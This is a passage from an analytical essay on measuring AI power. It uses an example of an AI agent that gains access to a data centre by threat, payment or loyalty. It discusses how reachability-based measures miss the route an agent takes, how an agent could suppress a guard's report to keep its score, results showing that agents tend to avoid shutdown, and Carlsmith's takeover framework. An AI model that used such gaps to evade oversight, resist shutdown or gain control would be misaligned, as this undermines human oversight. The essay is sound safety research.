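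*thoughts on gradual disempowerment* also describes a version of the scenario that its own objection doesn't rule out. Many companies compete to sell AI systems that are slightly misaligned but don't seek power. People come to think it is fine for the systems to use some resources for their own purposes, and they prefer products that play down the danger. People who disagree keep their investments, but their share of the economy shrinks. In Boulding's terms, AIs acquire property in this scenario because people come to accept that the AIs have a right to it.

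Others expect people to resist. *How to Count AIs* (2026) argues that humans will keep the right to vote and regulate AI, so the remedies for many kinds of disempowerment will be political. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises the gradual scenarios for showing a society that slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. He points out that they include feedback that worsens the danger but none that limits it. People form movements, movements provoke counter-movements, and fear of a technology can change how society uses it long before it arrives. Borrowing an image from the historian Roland, he says that technology opens a door but people still decide whether to go through it.

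This is a fair criticism of any forecast that treats the decline as automatic. Companies and governments have often had to change course under public pressure. But the opposition's strength depends on the same human contributions that AI would replace. An election result counts only if officials and soldiers act on it, and a strike works only if someone needs the strikers' work. In the earlier example, 25,000 people could defeat a threat while the ruler relied on human police, but once machines could punish 100,000 people a year, defeating it would take 250,000. Resistance is therefore most likely to work early, while people still have the most power, though they may also see the least reason to resist then.

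## Why reachability-based measures give all three the same score

Detecting whether an AI system is gaining power, or whether people are losing it, requires a way to measure power. Several proposed formal measures score a situation by the outcomes an agent could bring about from it. In Boulding's terms, they measure how much lies inside the possibility boundary. Because of how these reachability-based measures describe the world, they can give an AI agent the same score whether it got into the data centre by a threat, a payment or an appeal to loyalty.

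### States, actions and transition probabilities

The measures use a simplified model of the world, the Markov decision process, made up of states, actions and transition probabilities. A state describes the situation at one moment, and actions are what the agent can choose to do in that state. Transition probabilities give the chance of each next state, given the present state and the action. In the access case, the door is shut in one state and open in another. If the guard gives in to 70 per cent of threats, a threat opens the door with probability 0.7 and leaves it shut with probability 0.3.

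These probabilities depend only on the present state and the action, so anything about the past that affects the future has to be part of the state. For instance, if the guard is less likely to give in to a second threat than to a first, the model needs separate states for a guard who has heard no threats and a guard who has heard one.

A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state, such as "wait until the guard is alone, then offer money". A reward function represents a goal by giving each state a number for how good it is. We can use the transition probabilities and the policy to work out how likely the agent is to be in any state at any later time, and so how well the policy serves the goal.

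### POWER

Some AI researchers expect intelligent agents to seek resources and power whatever their goals, while others think this expectation projects human instincts onto machines. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) makes the question precise by treating power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. Its measure, POWER, is how well an agent could do starting from a given state, averaged over many possible goals.

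For each goal *R*, let *V*(*s*) be the most reward the agent could expect if it started in state *s* and followed the best policy. Later rewards count for less. A reward *t* steps ahead counts γᵗ times its full value, where γ is a number between 0 and 1. Then:

POWER(*s*) = (1 − γ)/γ × the average over goals of [*V*(*s*) − *R*(*s*)]

The formula subtracts *R*(*s*), the reward for the starting state, because the agent doesn't control where it starts. The factor (1 − γ)/γ turns the total into an average reward per step, which stops the score from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

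We also have to choose which goals to average over. A simple choice gives each state an independent random reward between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. An agent stuck in one state gets 1/2 on average. If it can choose between two end states (states it can never leave), it picks the better one, which averages 2/3. With *k* end states, the chance that all the rewards are below *x* is *x*ᵏ, so the best one averages *k*/(*k* + 1).

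Turner and colleagues used such models to prove that, in many environments where an agent can be shut down, avoiding shutdown is best for most goals. The proof works by shuffling rewards between states. Suppose an agent can choose between ten end states, one of which is shutdown. If we assign ten different rewards to these states in every possible order, shutdown gets the highest reward in only a tenth of the cases.

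### Empowerment

The idea of empowerment has its origins in biology. In *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv wanted a general drive that could guide any animal or robot when it had no particular task. They proposed that it should keep its options open. In *Empowerment*, a second paper from 2005, they looked for one measure that would cover different things worth having more of, such as sugar around a bacterium, a chimpanzee's status in its group and money in a person's bank account.

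In Boulding's terms, money gives exchange power and status often gives integrative power. Empowerment was therefore meant to score different sources of power in the same way, and its inventors considered it an advantage that the measure doesn't depend on what actions or states mean.

Empowerment is the most information, in bits, that an agent's actions can pass to the future state of the world:

Empowerment = the maximum of [*H*(*S*) − *H*(*S* | *A*)]

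Here *H*(*S*) is our uncertainty about the future state *S* before we know what the agent does, and *H*(*S* | *A*) is the uncertainty that remains once we know its action or series of actions *A*. The difference is the amount of information *A* gives about *S*. The maximum is over the probabilities with which the agent takes each possible *A*.

Suppose the agent can either ask the guard to open the door or do nothing, and the door opens only if the agent asks. If the guard always agrees, the agent's choice determines which of two states comes next, so its empowerment is 1 bit. If the guard agrees only half the time, the agent passes on the most information by asking 40 per cent of the time. *H*(*S*) is then 0.72 bits and *H*(*S* | *A*) is 0.40 bits, so empowerment falls to 0.32 bits.

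When every action has a certain result, no uncertainty about the result remains once we know the action. The formula then reduces to the base-2 logarithm of the number of states the agent can reach, as Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) show in an introduction also titled *Empowerment*. An agent that can reach 4 states has an empowerment of 2 bits, and one that can reach 8 has 3 bits.

### Relative reachability

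The third measure is a penalty for unnecessary damage. An agent whose job is to carry a box across a room should walk round a vase instead of knocking it over, even if its instructions don't mention the vase. Some earlier methods penalised an agent for doing anything it couldn't undo, but the penalty was the same for one broken vase as for a hundred. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) proposed a penalty that grows with the number of states the agent puts out of reach.

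Let *reach*(*x*, *y*) be the chance that an agent in state *x* could ever get to state *y*, if it followed the best policy for getting there. Then:

Penalty = the average over all states *y* of max[*reach*(baseline, *y*) − *reach*(current, *y*), 0]

The baseline is the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing instead of its last action. Taking the maximum with 0 counts only losses, so an agent can't make up for a broken vase by opening a door. Another version of *reach* gives less credit for states that take longer to get to.

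### Where the route drops out

None of these formulas has a term for the guard. In the access case, the agent acts, the guard responds, and the door opens or stays shut, but the transition probabilities connect the agent's action directly to the next state.

Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026) write out the missing step in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*. They measure a human's empowerment while a robot is also acting, so they average over what the robot might do. If we swap the roles and let the guard hear the agent before responding, the formula becomes:

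Chance of the next state, given the agent's action = the sum over the guard's responses of (chance of that response × chance of the next state, given the action and the response)

Suppose the guard gives in to 70 per cent of threats, and the worn lock opens on 90 per cent of tries. A threat then opens the door 63 per cent of the time (0.7 × 0.9). An agent that ignored the guard and disabled the lock with a 63 per cent chance of success would have the same transition probabilities. The averaging therefore removes the difference between threat and force, as well as the differences between Boulding's three kinds of power.

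It also leaves out the guard's reasons. The table combines the earlier examples, in which the agent threatened to release letters, paid 5 units, or relied on a loyal guard who counted half of the agent's gain of 10.

| Agent's action | How the guard compares opening with refusing | Chance that the door opens |
|---|---|---|
| Threatens the guard | −4 against −5 | 100% |
| Pays the guard | +1 against 0 | 100% |
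| Appeals to the guard's loyalty | +1 against 0 | 100% |
| Merely asks a guard who has no regard for it | −4 against 0 | 0% |

The guard's comparison determines the chance in the last column, but only that chance goes into the model. Turner and colleagues call two actions equivalent if they lead to the same next states with the same probabilities, so threatening the guard, paying them and appealing to them are equivalent. Klyubin and colleagues likewise suggest treating actions with the same effect as a single "logical action", unless we also take their costs into account.

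Whether two actions have the same effect depends on what we observe. In Klyubin and colleagues' example, turning a page with the left hand or the right has the same result if we observe only which page is showing, but different results if we also observe what the person feels. Similarly, the three routes have the same result if we observe only the door.

The formulas also leave out the guard's welfare, which falls by 4 units after the threat and rises by 1 after the payment. Adding it to the description of each state wouldn't be enough to make it affect the score. With random goals, a state with a miserable guard is worth as much on average as one with a contented guard, because the state with the miserable guard gets the higher reward half the time. Turner and colleagues say they don't yet formally understand when agents that seek POWER tend to take power away from others.

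Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that proofs like Turner and colleagues' don't establish that AI agents would disempower humanity. He grants that money would help with many of his goals, but says he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. A salary and the money from an undetected robbery would give him the same POWER if they left him with the same options. POWER can therefore show that money is useful for many goals, but not which ways of getting it an agent would refuse.

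The same is true of the decision trees in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025), in which an agent moves through choices and chance events to a final outcome. The agent compares its options by the probability distributions over final outcomes that each would leave available, and its own past choices don't matter. An agent facing the open door would therefore rank its options the same way whether it had spent months befriending the guard or a minute threatening them.

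### The access case with four end states

The following calculation is an original illustration with invented numbers. Suppose the agent can use the open data centre in four ways: train a new model, store copies of itself, read the company's files or switch the machines off. Each use is certain to lead to a different end state, and for now the states contain no information about how the agent got in.

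Once the door is open, the agent can reach 4 end states with its next action, whichever route it used, so its empowerment is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. With independent random rewards, its POWER is the average of the highest of the four rewards, which is 4/5.

Relative reachability covers six states here: the shut door, the open door and the four end states. If the agent had done nothing, it could still have reached all six, since it could have asked the guard later. If nobody can shut the door again, opening it makes one of the six, the shut door, unreachable, so the penalty is 1/6 for every route.

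The scores differ if some routes are less likely to work. Suppose a refusal leaves the agent outside for good, in an end state with a POWER of 1/2. A route that works 90 per cent of the time then has an expected POWER of 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.77, compared with 0.65 for one that works half the time. If people resist threats more often than they turn down money, a threat will have the lower score. This difference comes only from the chance of success, so a bribe that worked half the time would also score 0.65.

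An agent's skill can affect the scores in the same way. POWER assumes that the agent finds the best policy, however hard that is. Turner and colleagues point out that some policy would have a person choose a winning lottery ticket, though it seems wrong to say that the person has the power to win. They also define a version that uses the best policy the agent knows. An agent that was good at finding secrets but bad at earning money would score higher on that version when threats were possible, because it would be more likely to get in.

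Having several routes doesn't necessarily raise the score either. If the guard would certainly give in to a threat, money and friendship don't let the agent reach any new states. Extra routes help only when no single route is certain to work. If each had an independent 50 per cent chance of working and the agent could try all three, it would get in 87.5 per cent of the time.

### Recording the payment

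So far, the calculation has left out what the payment costs the agent. Krakovna and colleagues mention a similar gap in their own measure, which counts the time needed to reach a state but not any reward the agent gives up on the way. In Turner and colleagues' model, rewards depend only on states, so spending 5 units makes no difference unless the states include the agent's money.

Suppose they do, and the agent starts with exactly 5 units of money. If it pays the guard, it can reach 4 end states once the door is open. A successful threat or appeal to loyalty leaves the money unspent, so the agent can also choose to rent computers elsewhere or hire an engineer, for a total of 6 reachable end states.

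| | Threat | Exchange | Loyalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| End states within reach | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| Empowerment | 2.58 bits | 2 bits | 2.58 bits |
| POWER | 6/7 | 4/5 | 6/7 |
| Relative reachability penalty | 2/9 | 4/9 | 2/9 |

The penalties are calculated over nine states: the shut door, the open door with the money unspent, the open door with the money spent, and the six end states. If the agent threatens the guard, it can no longer reach two of them, the shut door and the open door with the money spent. If it pays, it can no longer reach four: the shut door, the open door with the money unspent, and the two end states that need money.

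The measures now separate exchange from the other two routes, but they rank honest payment last. An agent maximising its POWER or empowerment would threaten the guard rather than pay. Even relative reachability, which Krakovna and colleagues designed to discourage damage, would penalise the payment more than the threat. Threat and loyalty still score the same, although a threatened guard is left frightened and a loyal one is glad to have helped.

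Payment comes last because it moves options from the agent to the guard, and the measures count only the agent's. With the 5 units, the guard can now do things they couldn't do before. Heitzig and Potham (2026) make a related criticism of relative reachability in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*. They write that it measures what an agent's actions rule out from the agent's own perspective, rather than what people can do. They propose measuring how reliably people could attain their goals.

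The gap between exchange and the other routes also depends on the agent's budget and on what it gives the guard. An agent with 1,000 units could pay the guard and still afford the computers or the engineer, so it could reach 6 end states by any route. An agent that instead offered a service requiring little effort, such as doing the guard's paperwork, would also lose hardly anything. In both cases the three scores would be equal again, even though the agent had used exchange.

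### What the guard does next

The guard's reaction can change the order again. A guard who gave in to a threat may resent it and call the police, while one who was well paid may offer another deal. Such reactions can affect the scores only if they depend on something in the state. In Heitzig and Potham's model, a robot's past behaviour can influence what people do through its effect on the state of the world. A model of the access case could therefore include a state in which the door is open and the guard is angry.

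The next table shows how many end states the agent could reach under different assumptions. Each of the last four rows starts from the case in which the state includes the agent's money and adds one reaction.

| What the state includes | Threat | Exchange | Loyalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only whether the door is open | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| The agent's money as well | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| Money, and a threatened guard who calls the police, closing off 3 end states | 3 | 4 | 6 |
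| Money, and a paid guard who offers more deals, opening 3 end states | 6 | 7 | 6 |
| Money, and a frightened guard who gives in to further demands, opening 2 end states | 8 | 4 | 6 |
| Money, and a loyal guard who feels used and warns colleagues, closing off 3 end states | 6 | 4 | 3 |

With *k* end states, empowerment is log₂ *k* and POWER is *k*/(*k* + 1). Both increase with *k*, so both rank the routes by their number of end states. Threat comes last in the third row, with 1.58 bits and a POWER of 3/4, but first in the fifth, with 3 bits and 8/9. Exchange comes first only in the fourth row, and loyalty comes last in the sixth.

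Which row is most realistic depends on how people behave. Baldwin's observation that threats provoke resistance supports the third row, while the fifth fits a victim who has nobody to ask for help. The measures can't determine which is most realistic, because the modeller has to specify the guard's reactions first.

An agent could also raise its score by preventing the reaction. If it threatened the guard and then stopped the guard from reaching the police, it would have 6 end states again instead of 3. A delayed reaction can also leave empowerment unchanged, because empowerment depends on how many actions ahead we look. If the agent needs only one action to use the data centre and the police arrive after two, its empowerment measured one action ahead will be the same with or without the police.

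### Writing the route into the state

A simpler approach might be to record the route in the state, so that "door open after a threat" and "door open after a payment" are different states. Suppose the four end states are labelled by route too, and the agent's money and the guard's reactions make no difference. The agent can then reach four end states by any route, such as four labelled "threat" after a threat. Empowerment is still 2 bits and POWER is still 4/5 for every route.

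The relative reachability penalty rises by the same amount for each route. There are now sixteen states: one with the door shut, three with it open and twelve end states. Once the agent has used one route, it can reach only five of the sixteen, so the penalty is 11/16 whether it threatened, paid or appealed to loyalty.

The labels do affect the agent's score before it acts. If we look two actions ahead and exclude waiting, the agent outside the door can now bring about twelve end states instead of four. Its empowerment rises from 2 bits to log₂ 12 = 3.58 bits, although it can't do anything new with the data centre.

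Klyubin and colleagues found a similar effect in a grid world, where an agent moves between squares. The agent can reach 61 squares within five moves, which gives it an empowerment of 5.93 bits. Adding a nearby box that the agent can push leaves its empowerment at 5.93 bits if its sensor detects only its own position, but can raise it to 7.79 bits if the sensor also detects the box's position. Whoever sets up the model chooses what the sensor detects, and so affects how powerful the agent appears.

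### When the scores must be equal

If two different routes leave an agent facing the same states, actions and transition probabilities, any measure calculated from these alone must give both situations the same score. In POWER, the transition probabilities determine how much time each policy spends in each state, and therefore the best reward for each goal. In empowerment, they determine how much information the agent's actions can pass on. In relative reachability, they determine which states the agent could get to. For the scores to match, we also have to average POWER over the same goals, look the same number of actions ahead for empowerment, and use the same baseline for relative reachability.

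This result assumes that the guard's responses depend only on the state and the agent's latest action, but not that rewards are random or outcomes certain. A guard who tried to work out the agent's whole strategy might respond differently whenever that strategy changed, leaving no single set of transition probabilities to use. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) points out that the usual formula for empowerment doesn't extend directly to several interacting agents. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues deal with this by fixing the other party's policy before calculating a score, which brings back the averaging that removes the route.

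But two situations can have equal scores and offer different options. Suppose a threatened guard warns the owner, who encrypts the company's files, but the guard's fear lets the agent change the alarm system. The agent has lost one end state and gained another, so it can still reach four. Its empowerment is still 2 bits, and with independent random rewards its POWER is still 4/5. Relative reachability does count the loss, because gains can't offset it. Krakovna and colleagues make the same point about an agent that replaces a dish of sushi on a conveyor belt with a vase. The agent's empowerment might not change, so a penalty for lost empowerment could miss the damage.

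If a measure treats all end states as equally important, adding detail to the states can separate the routes only by showing how each route affects what the agent can do later. Including money did this and lowered the score for exchange, and including the police did the same for threat. Adding a label did not separate the routes, because an agent that had used a threat could still reach as many end states as one that had paid.

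The other way to separate the routes is to treat end states differently. POWER depends heavily on which goals we average over, and if every goal rewarded only shutdown, the shutdown state would have the highest POWER. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving some states more weight in their penalty, perhaps by learning from human feedback which ones people care about. Such weights could make every state that follows a threat count against the agent. The scores would then differ, but only because people had already decided that threats were worse.

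## Whether the route matters if the control is the same

An AI agent inside the data centre can do the same things there whether it threatened or paid the guard to get in. Giving both cases the same score seems right if we are measuring what the agent can do next, but it is badly misleading if we are measuring whether the agent has done something wrong.

### Dahl's four parts of power

In *The Concept of Power* (1957), the political scientist Robert Dahl says that A has power over B if A can get B to do something that B wouldn't otherwise do. A policeman who makes drivers turn off the main road has power over them, but someone who stands on a street corner ordering them to keep to the right doesn't, because they would do that anyway.

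Dahl describes A's power over B by its base, means, scope and amount. The base is the resources A could use, and the means are what A does with them. The scope is what A can get B to do, and the amount is how much A's action changes the chance that B does it. An American president's base includes the veto, government jobs to hand out and personal charm. The president can use these by threatening a veto, promising a job or charming a senator, and these three means are very close to Boulding's threat, exchange and integrative power.

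The amount of power A has over B is *M* = *p*₁ − *p*₂, where *p*₁ is the chance that B responds if A acts and *p*₂ is the chance if A doesn't. Suppose a student has a 1 per cent chance of reading a book over the holidays. If the teacher asks politely and the chance stays at 1 per cent, *M* is 0. If the teacher threatens to fail the student and the chance rises to 99 per cent, *M* is 0.98. In the access case, the guard never opens the door unprompted but always opens it after the threat, the payment or the appeal to loyalty, so *M* is 1 for all three.

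Dahl held that we should compare people's power by the responses they can get. Their resources and methods matter to the comparison only because they help us predict those responses. By this reasoning, a measure of power can leave out the route and still be coherent.

He didn't think the amount of power was all that mattered, though. He wrote that we can state the amount of someone's power only for a given means and scope, and that two people's power is comparable only if their means are comparable too. He left researchers to decide what counts as comparable for their purpose. Someone counting the doors an agent can open may reasonably treat a threat and a payment as comparable, even though someone deciding whether to leave the agent running might not.

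### The case for ignoring the route

The argument for a measure that ignores the route is about giving warning:

1. A warning measure should flag any great gain in control, because people may be unable to reverse it.
2. An agent that behaved well while gaining control can still misuse it later.
3. A measure without moral terms is easier to compute and harder to argue away.
4. A warning measure should therefore ignore the route.

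The claim about great gains assumes that we can tell which gains are great. Tarsney proves that we can't always do this if we know almost nothing about an agent's goals. No complete ranking of situations by power guarantees that such an agent is more likely to choose the higher-ranked of two situations.

His proof can be adapted to the four uses of the data centre. In position X, the agent can rule out one use, leaving the other three equally likely. In position Y, it can raise the chance of one use to 1/2, leaving the others at 1/6 each.

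| What the agent values | Best expected result in X | Best expected result in Y |
|---|---|---|
| Three uses worth 1, one worth 0 | 1 | 5/6 |
| One use worth 1, three worth 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Average over independent random rewards (POWER) | 0.6 | 0.6 |

An agent that is easy to please prefers X because it only needs to avoid one bad outcome, while an agent that is hard to please prefers Y. POWER averages over many goals and is the same for both positions, so it can't be used to predict either choice.

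In Tarsney's model, absolute power is the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. Any agent would find it at least as good as any other position, and would find near-absolute power almost as attractive. Tarsney concludes that power-seeking is easier to predict in agents with a good chance of gaining that much power than in agents facing strong rivals, for whom seeking power is risky and means giving up other things they want.

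False alarms are also easier to manage when the threshold is high. Suppose 10,000 agents pass a low threshold in a year, 9,900 by providing useful services and 100 by extortion. Inspectors who can investigate only 500 of them, chosen at random, will catch about 5 extortionists. If only 20 agents pass a much higher threshold, the inspectors can investigate them all without knowing beforehand which route each one took.

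A measure of how much control an AI has can also detect gains made without demanding anything of anyone. Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, points out that changing the physical world changes what others can do in it. An AI could take over a region's water supply by drilling deeper wells, without threatening, paying or charming anyone. A measure limited to Boulding's three kinds of power would miss this.

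### Does good conduct count for anything?

An agent that paid the guard can still sabotage the data centre later. But its conduct may provide evidence about its goals that people would want to use.

Suppose half of all agents would never make a threat, and the other half are opportunists who threaten the guard whenever they think they can get away with it and otherwise pay. Any agent that makes a threat is therefore an opportunist. If opportunists pay half the time, an agent that pays has a 67 per cent chance of being one that never threatens. If people watch the agents so closely that opportunists pay 95 per cent of the time, that chance is only 51 per cent, barely above the 50 per cent before the payment.

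A payment is therefore weak evidence that an agent is safe, while a threat is strong evidence that it isn't. This is a reason to give an agent little credit for good behaviour, especially when it knows people are watching, but not a reason to ignore bad behaviour.

Thorstad gives a reason to think that good behaviour can be stable. He would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her, and he denies that this is mere luck, because his upbringing and capacity to learn made the opposite preference very unlikely. He argues that a capable AI with reasonably good training could likewise reliably reject harmful actions, however many there are. This is plausible for agents whose training worked, but an opportunist under close watch would also pay the guard, so observers would still struggle to tell the two apart.

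### Can a measure without moral terms be argued away?

Whether a demand counts as a threat can depend on the baseline, as with the agent that threatened to stop doing the guard's paperwork. A company could dispute the baseline for years, but it would find it harder to deny that its agent can now open the door.

The company could still dispute the list of states. Thorstad imagines adding a region called Dreamland, a large network of harmless states that an agent can move around in but never leave. Each state might be an internal activity such as counting sheep. An agent that could settle in any of 99 such states would have no control over anybody, but with independent random rewards its POWER would be 0.99, compared with 0.8 for an agent in the open data centre with its four uses.

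Thorstad uses Dreamland against the argument that most goals give an agent reason to avoid shutdown. If agents would enter Dreamland, people could make them safe by offering it. If agents would treat all those states as much the same, we can't infer much from shutdown being only one state among many.

Dreamland weakens the claim that a measure is hard to argue away if it leaves out moral terms, because someone still has to decide which differences between states matter. That question may be easier to settle than whether a demand was legitimate. Engineers can check whether an agent can open a particular door, and they could agree beforehand to count only states outside the agent's own computer.

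### The case for recording the route

The opposing argument has more premises:

1. The routes do different amounts of harm on the way to control.
2. They differ in how easily people can leave.
3. They differ in who notices.
4. They need different remedies.
5. A measure that ignores the route flags useful service alongside extortion.
6. A measure should therefore record the route.

The routes can differ greatly in the harm they do. In the access case, a million threatened guards would lose 4 million units, while a million paid guards would gain 1 million. But someone could measure this harm separately, without changing the measure of control. The harm done in gaining control may also be small compared with the harm done afterwards. If the agent used the data centre to do 10,000 units of damage, the 5-unit difference between threatening a guard and paying one would hardly affect the total.

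At first, a paid guard can stop helping more easily than a threatened one. The paid guard can turn down the next offer, but the agent will still know about the letters if the threatened guard refuses. A loyal guard could stop helping but may not want to. These differences can fade, as they did for the hospital that gave up its own schedulers. How easily people can leave depends on their present alternatives, so we can measure those directly instead of inferring them from the route.

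The routes also differ in who has something to report. The threatened guard knows that something is wrong but may keep quiet to protect the secret. A payment may show up in the accounts. A loyal guard may see nothing to report. Suppose each threat has a 30 per cent chance of being reported, each payment 10 per cent and each appeal to loyalty 1 per cent, and that the reports are independent. An agent that opens ten doors then has a 97 per cent chance of being reported at least once if it uses threats, 65 per cent if it pays and about 10 per cent if it relies on loyalty.

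With these invented figures, loyalty gives the agent more control in the long run because people are less likely to stop it. The route is therefore worth recording even if we care only about the amount of control. This fits Dahl's view that an actor's methods are worth studying because they help us predict how others will respond.

The strongest reason to distinguish the routes is that a remedy for one can be useless against another. A spending limit stops the agent from paying the guard but not from using the letters. Telling the employer about the letters weakens the threat but not the guard's loyalty to the agent. Against loyalty, the employer could add a second guard who has never dealt with the agent. But people choose a remedy after the alarm goes off, so the alarm doesn't have to identify the route if somebody then investigates quickly enough.

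### Blocking one route

A remedy may also push an agent towards another route. Carlsmith's framework helps to show when this happens. It compares an AI's best plan for taking over the world with its best harmless alternative, and the same comparison works for smaller grabs for power. Five things matter:

- how much the AI values the harmless alternative
- how much it values the result of a successful takeover
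- its inhibitions, meaning how much it dislikes what it would have to do on the way
- its chance of success
- how bad it would find a failed attempt

The route affects the last three most directly. The table below applies the framework to the access case, using invented numbers. The expected value is the chance of success times the value of getting in minus the dislike of the means, plus the chance of failure times the value after failure.

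| Agent's plan | Chance of success | Value of getting in | Dislike of the means | Value after failure | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threaten the guard | 90% | 100 | 60 | −20 | 34 |
| Pay the guard | 70% | 100 | 0 | 10 | 73 |
| Appeal to loyalty | 60% | 100 | 10 | 20 | 62 |
| Leave the door alone | – | – | – | – | 50 |

The agent pays. If the owner stops it from spending money, it appeals to the guard's loyalty instead. If the owner also replaces the guard with a stranger, only the threat is left, and the agent prefers to leave the door alone. Without its inhibition against threats, the agent would value the threat at 88 and choose it from the start.

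Carlsmith argues that the classic case for AI takeover assumes an AI so capable that it could easily take over in many different ways. Such an AI could find a route that none of its inhibitions ruled out, so blocking one route would achieve little. Weaker AIs have fewer routes, so even rough training against deception or harming people might be enough to stop them. The route therefore matters most while AIs still have few good options.

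### Useful service and three kinds of disempowerment

Absolute power in Tarsney's sense is not always cause for alarm. In his example, some friends are ordering pizza, and all of them like mushrooms and green peppers. They are so deferential that if anyone suggested other toppings, the rest would agree. Each friend therefore has absolute power over the pizza, but none of them has lost anything. A well-liked AI assistant could likewise have great power in this sense because its users would go along with its suggestions.

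Bales distinguishes power to do things from power over people to explain why such cases look harmless. A researcher who cures cancer may become rich and able to do much more, and the cure lets patients do more too. But if one person gains illegitimate power over another, the other person is by definition in a worse position.

He then separates three ways AI could disempower people. Domination means AI systems have illegitimate power over people. Incapacitation means people lose the ability to build good lives, for instance by finding food, shelter and friends. Disenfranchisement means humanity loses its influence over the course of civilisation.

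Thorstad points out that power in Turner and colleagues' theorems is none of these. An agent that tries to get better at achieving its goals might want to benefit humanity, save the whales or drink green tea. He is right that a high score alone doesn't show that people have lost anything. But it can still be a useful warning, since an agent usually needs considerable power before it can disenfranchise anyone.

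The route matters most to whether the AI dominates people. Threatening the guard is clearly domination, but paying the guard may not be. Bales mentions one view on which power over someone is domination unless the holder uses it for that person's benefit, so an AI that hired people purely for its own ends would dominate them even if they gained. On a second view, the AI would not dominate them as long as they did benefit. Bales leans towards the first, stricter view, which would imply that many ordinary employers dominate their workers too.

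Some philosophers hold that being able to control people illegitimately is domination, even if the ability is never used. On that view, an AI that became powerful through fair trade could dominate people without ever having threatened them.

The route matters much less for disenfranchisement. If AI systems make all the important decisions and people can't take them back, humanity has lost its influence whether it was frightened, paid or charmed into handing them over.

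### Takeover by persuasion

Commenters on Carlsmith's framework disagreed about whether the route to control matters. Matthew Barnett, who argued that AIs would rather trade than conquer, was discussing violent or unlawful takeovers. Another commenter replied that people should also fear persuasion, because without anyone breaking a law, AIs might spread an ideology so compelling that people would willingly starve to feed a growing robot economy.

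Barnett answered that it is very hard to tell honest persuasion from propaganda in speculative cases like this, and that most real cases would fall somewhere in between, so he preferred to focus on violent takeover. But this difficulty also supports a measure that ignores the route. If observers can't reliably tell propaganda from argument, they could at least check whether people can still change their minds and reverse decisions.

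Bales notes that AI systems could influence civilisation by shaping what people believe and want. People would then keep their formal influence but use it as the AI preferred. Because they could still vote to switch the AI off, a check of what they are able to do might show no loss, even though none of them would ever vote that way. Detecting this would require looking at how people came to hold their views.

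Barnett also defends peaceful takeover on moral grounds. He imagines robots that behave and feel exactly as humans do and come to own most of the world's wealth lawfully. He sees no reason to object just because the robots are made of silicon. Owen Cotton-Barratt agrees that such beings should be free to grow rich, but thinks their creators have a special responsibility for how they turn out, as we would for a nursery of babies if an oracle had told us they would be extremely influential.

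Barnett's example is a good argument that the route can affect whether a transfer of power is fair. It doesn't show that people should stop watching for large transfers, because they would have to know what the robots were like before deciding that nothing was wrong.

### When the route changes the verdict

Suppose two maintenance agents each need a guard to open a storeroom every night. The owner lets each spend 5 units a night on the guard's overtime. One agent pays the guard, while the other keeps the money and threatens to publish the guard's letters. Both get the door opened every night and can reach the same shelves, but the owner should keep the first agent and shut down the second.

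Suppose an agent comes to run a country's power grid, and nobody is left who could run it without the agent. It could have got there by blackmailing the engineers who might have objected, or by winning every contract with a better service. A court should treat these cases very differently, but in both the country should train new engineers and build a way to run the grid without the agent.

The examples differ in their stakes. Suppose people put the chance of serious misuse at 1 per cent for an agent that has always paid and 20 per cent for one that has made threats. They would protect themselves by shutting down the storeroom agent or building a backup for the grid.

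| Case | Cost of protection | Loss from misuse | Expected loss at 1% | Expected loss at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Storeroom | 100 | 1,000 | 10 | 200 |
| Power grid | 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 200,000 |

Protecting the storeroom is worth the cost only after a threat, but a backup for the grid is worth ten times its cost even if the agent has never threatened anyone. Proof that the agent was benevolent could make the backup not worth its cost, but only if it brought the chance of misuse below 0.1 per cent.

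## Measures that could tell the three kinds apart

In the storeroom example, measuring the guards' power is more promising than measuring the maintenance agents' power. Both agents can reach the same shelves, so the owner can't decide which one to shut down by measuring what they can do. But a threat takes away the guard's option to keep the door shut without suffering for it, while an offer gives the guard a new option.

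### What a person could attain

*Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) proposed a measure of people's power that an AI could try to increase. Heitzig and Potham derived a revised version from axioms in 2026. In this measure, a goal is a set of states in which the person would have what they wanted. The AI doesn't need to know which goal someone holds, because it estimates, for every goal on a list, how likely the person would be to attain it if they pursued it, given how the AI and everybody else behave.

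This estimate is the person's capability for the goal. If state *s* already satisfies goal *g*, the capability is 1. Otherwise:

C(*s*, *g*) = γ × the expected value of C at the next state

As in the formula for POWER, γ makes later results count for less. If everything ends without the person attaining the goal, the capability is 0. Someone with a 90 per cent chance of attaining a goal in one step has a capability of 0.891 when γ is 0.99. The person's individual power combines the capabilities for all the goals:

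I(*s*) = log₂ of the sum over goals of C(*s*, *g*)^ζ

The exponent ζ is greater than 1, so reliable options count for more than unreliable ones. If ζ is 2, someone who can choose between two certain outcomes has log₂(1 + 1) = 1 bit of power. If the choice is instead between two coin tosses, with four different possible outcomes in total, the person has a capability of 1/2 for each outcome, and so log₂(4 × 1/4) = 0 bits of power.

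Heitzig and Potham favour setting the exponent ζ to 2 for symmetry. A person who can bring about any of *k* outcomes for certain has log₂ *k* bits. If chance picks one of the *k* outcomes whatever the person does, the formula gives (1 − ζ) × log₂ *k*, which is minus log₂ *k* when ζ is 2. The symmetry makes 2 a tidy convention, but it isn't evidence of how much people value reliability.

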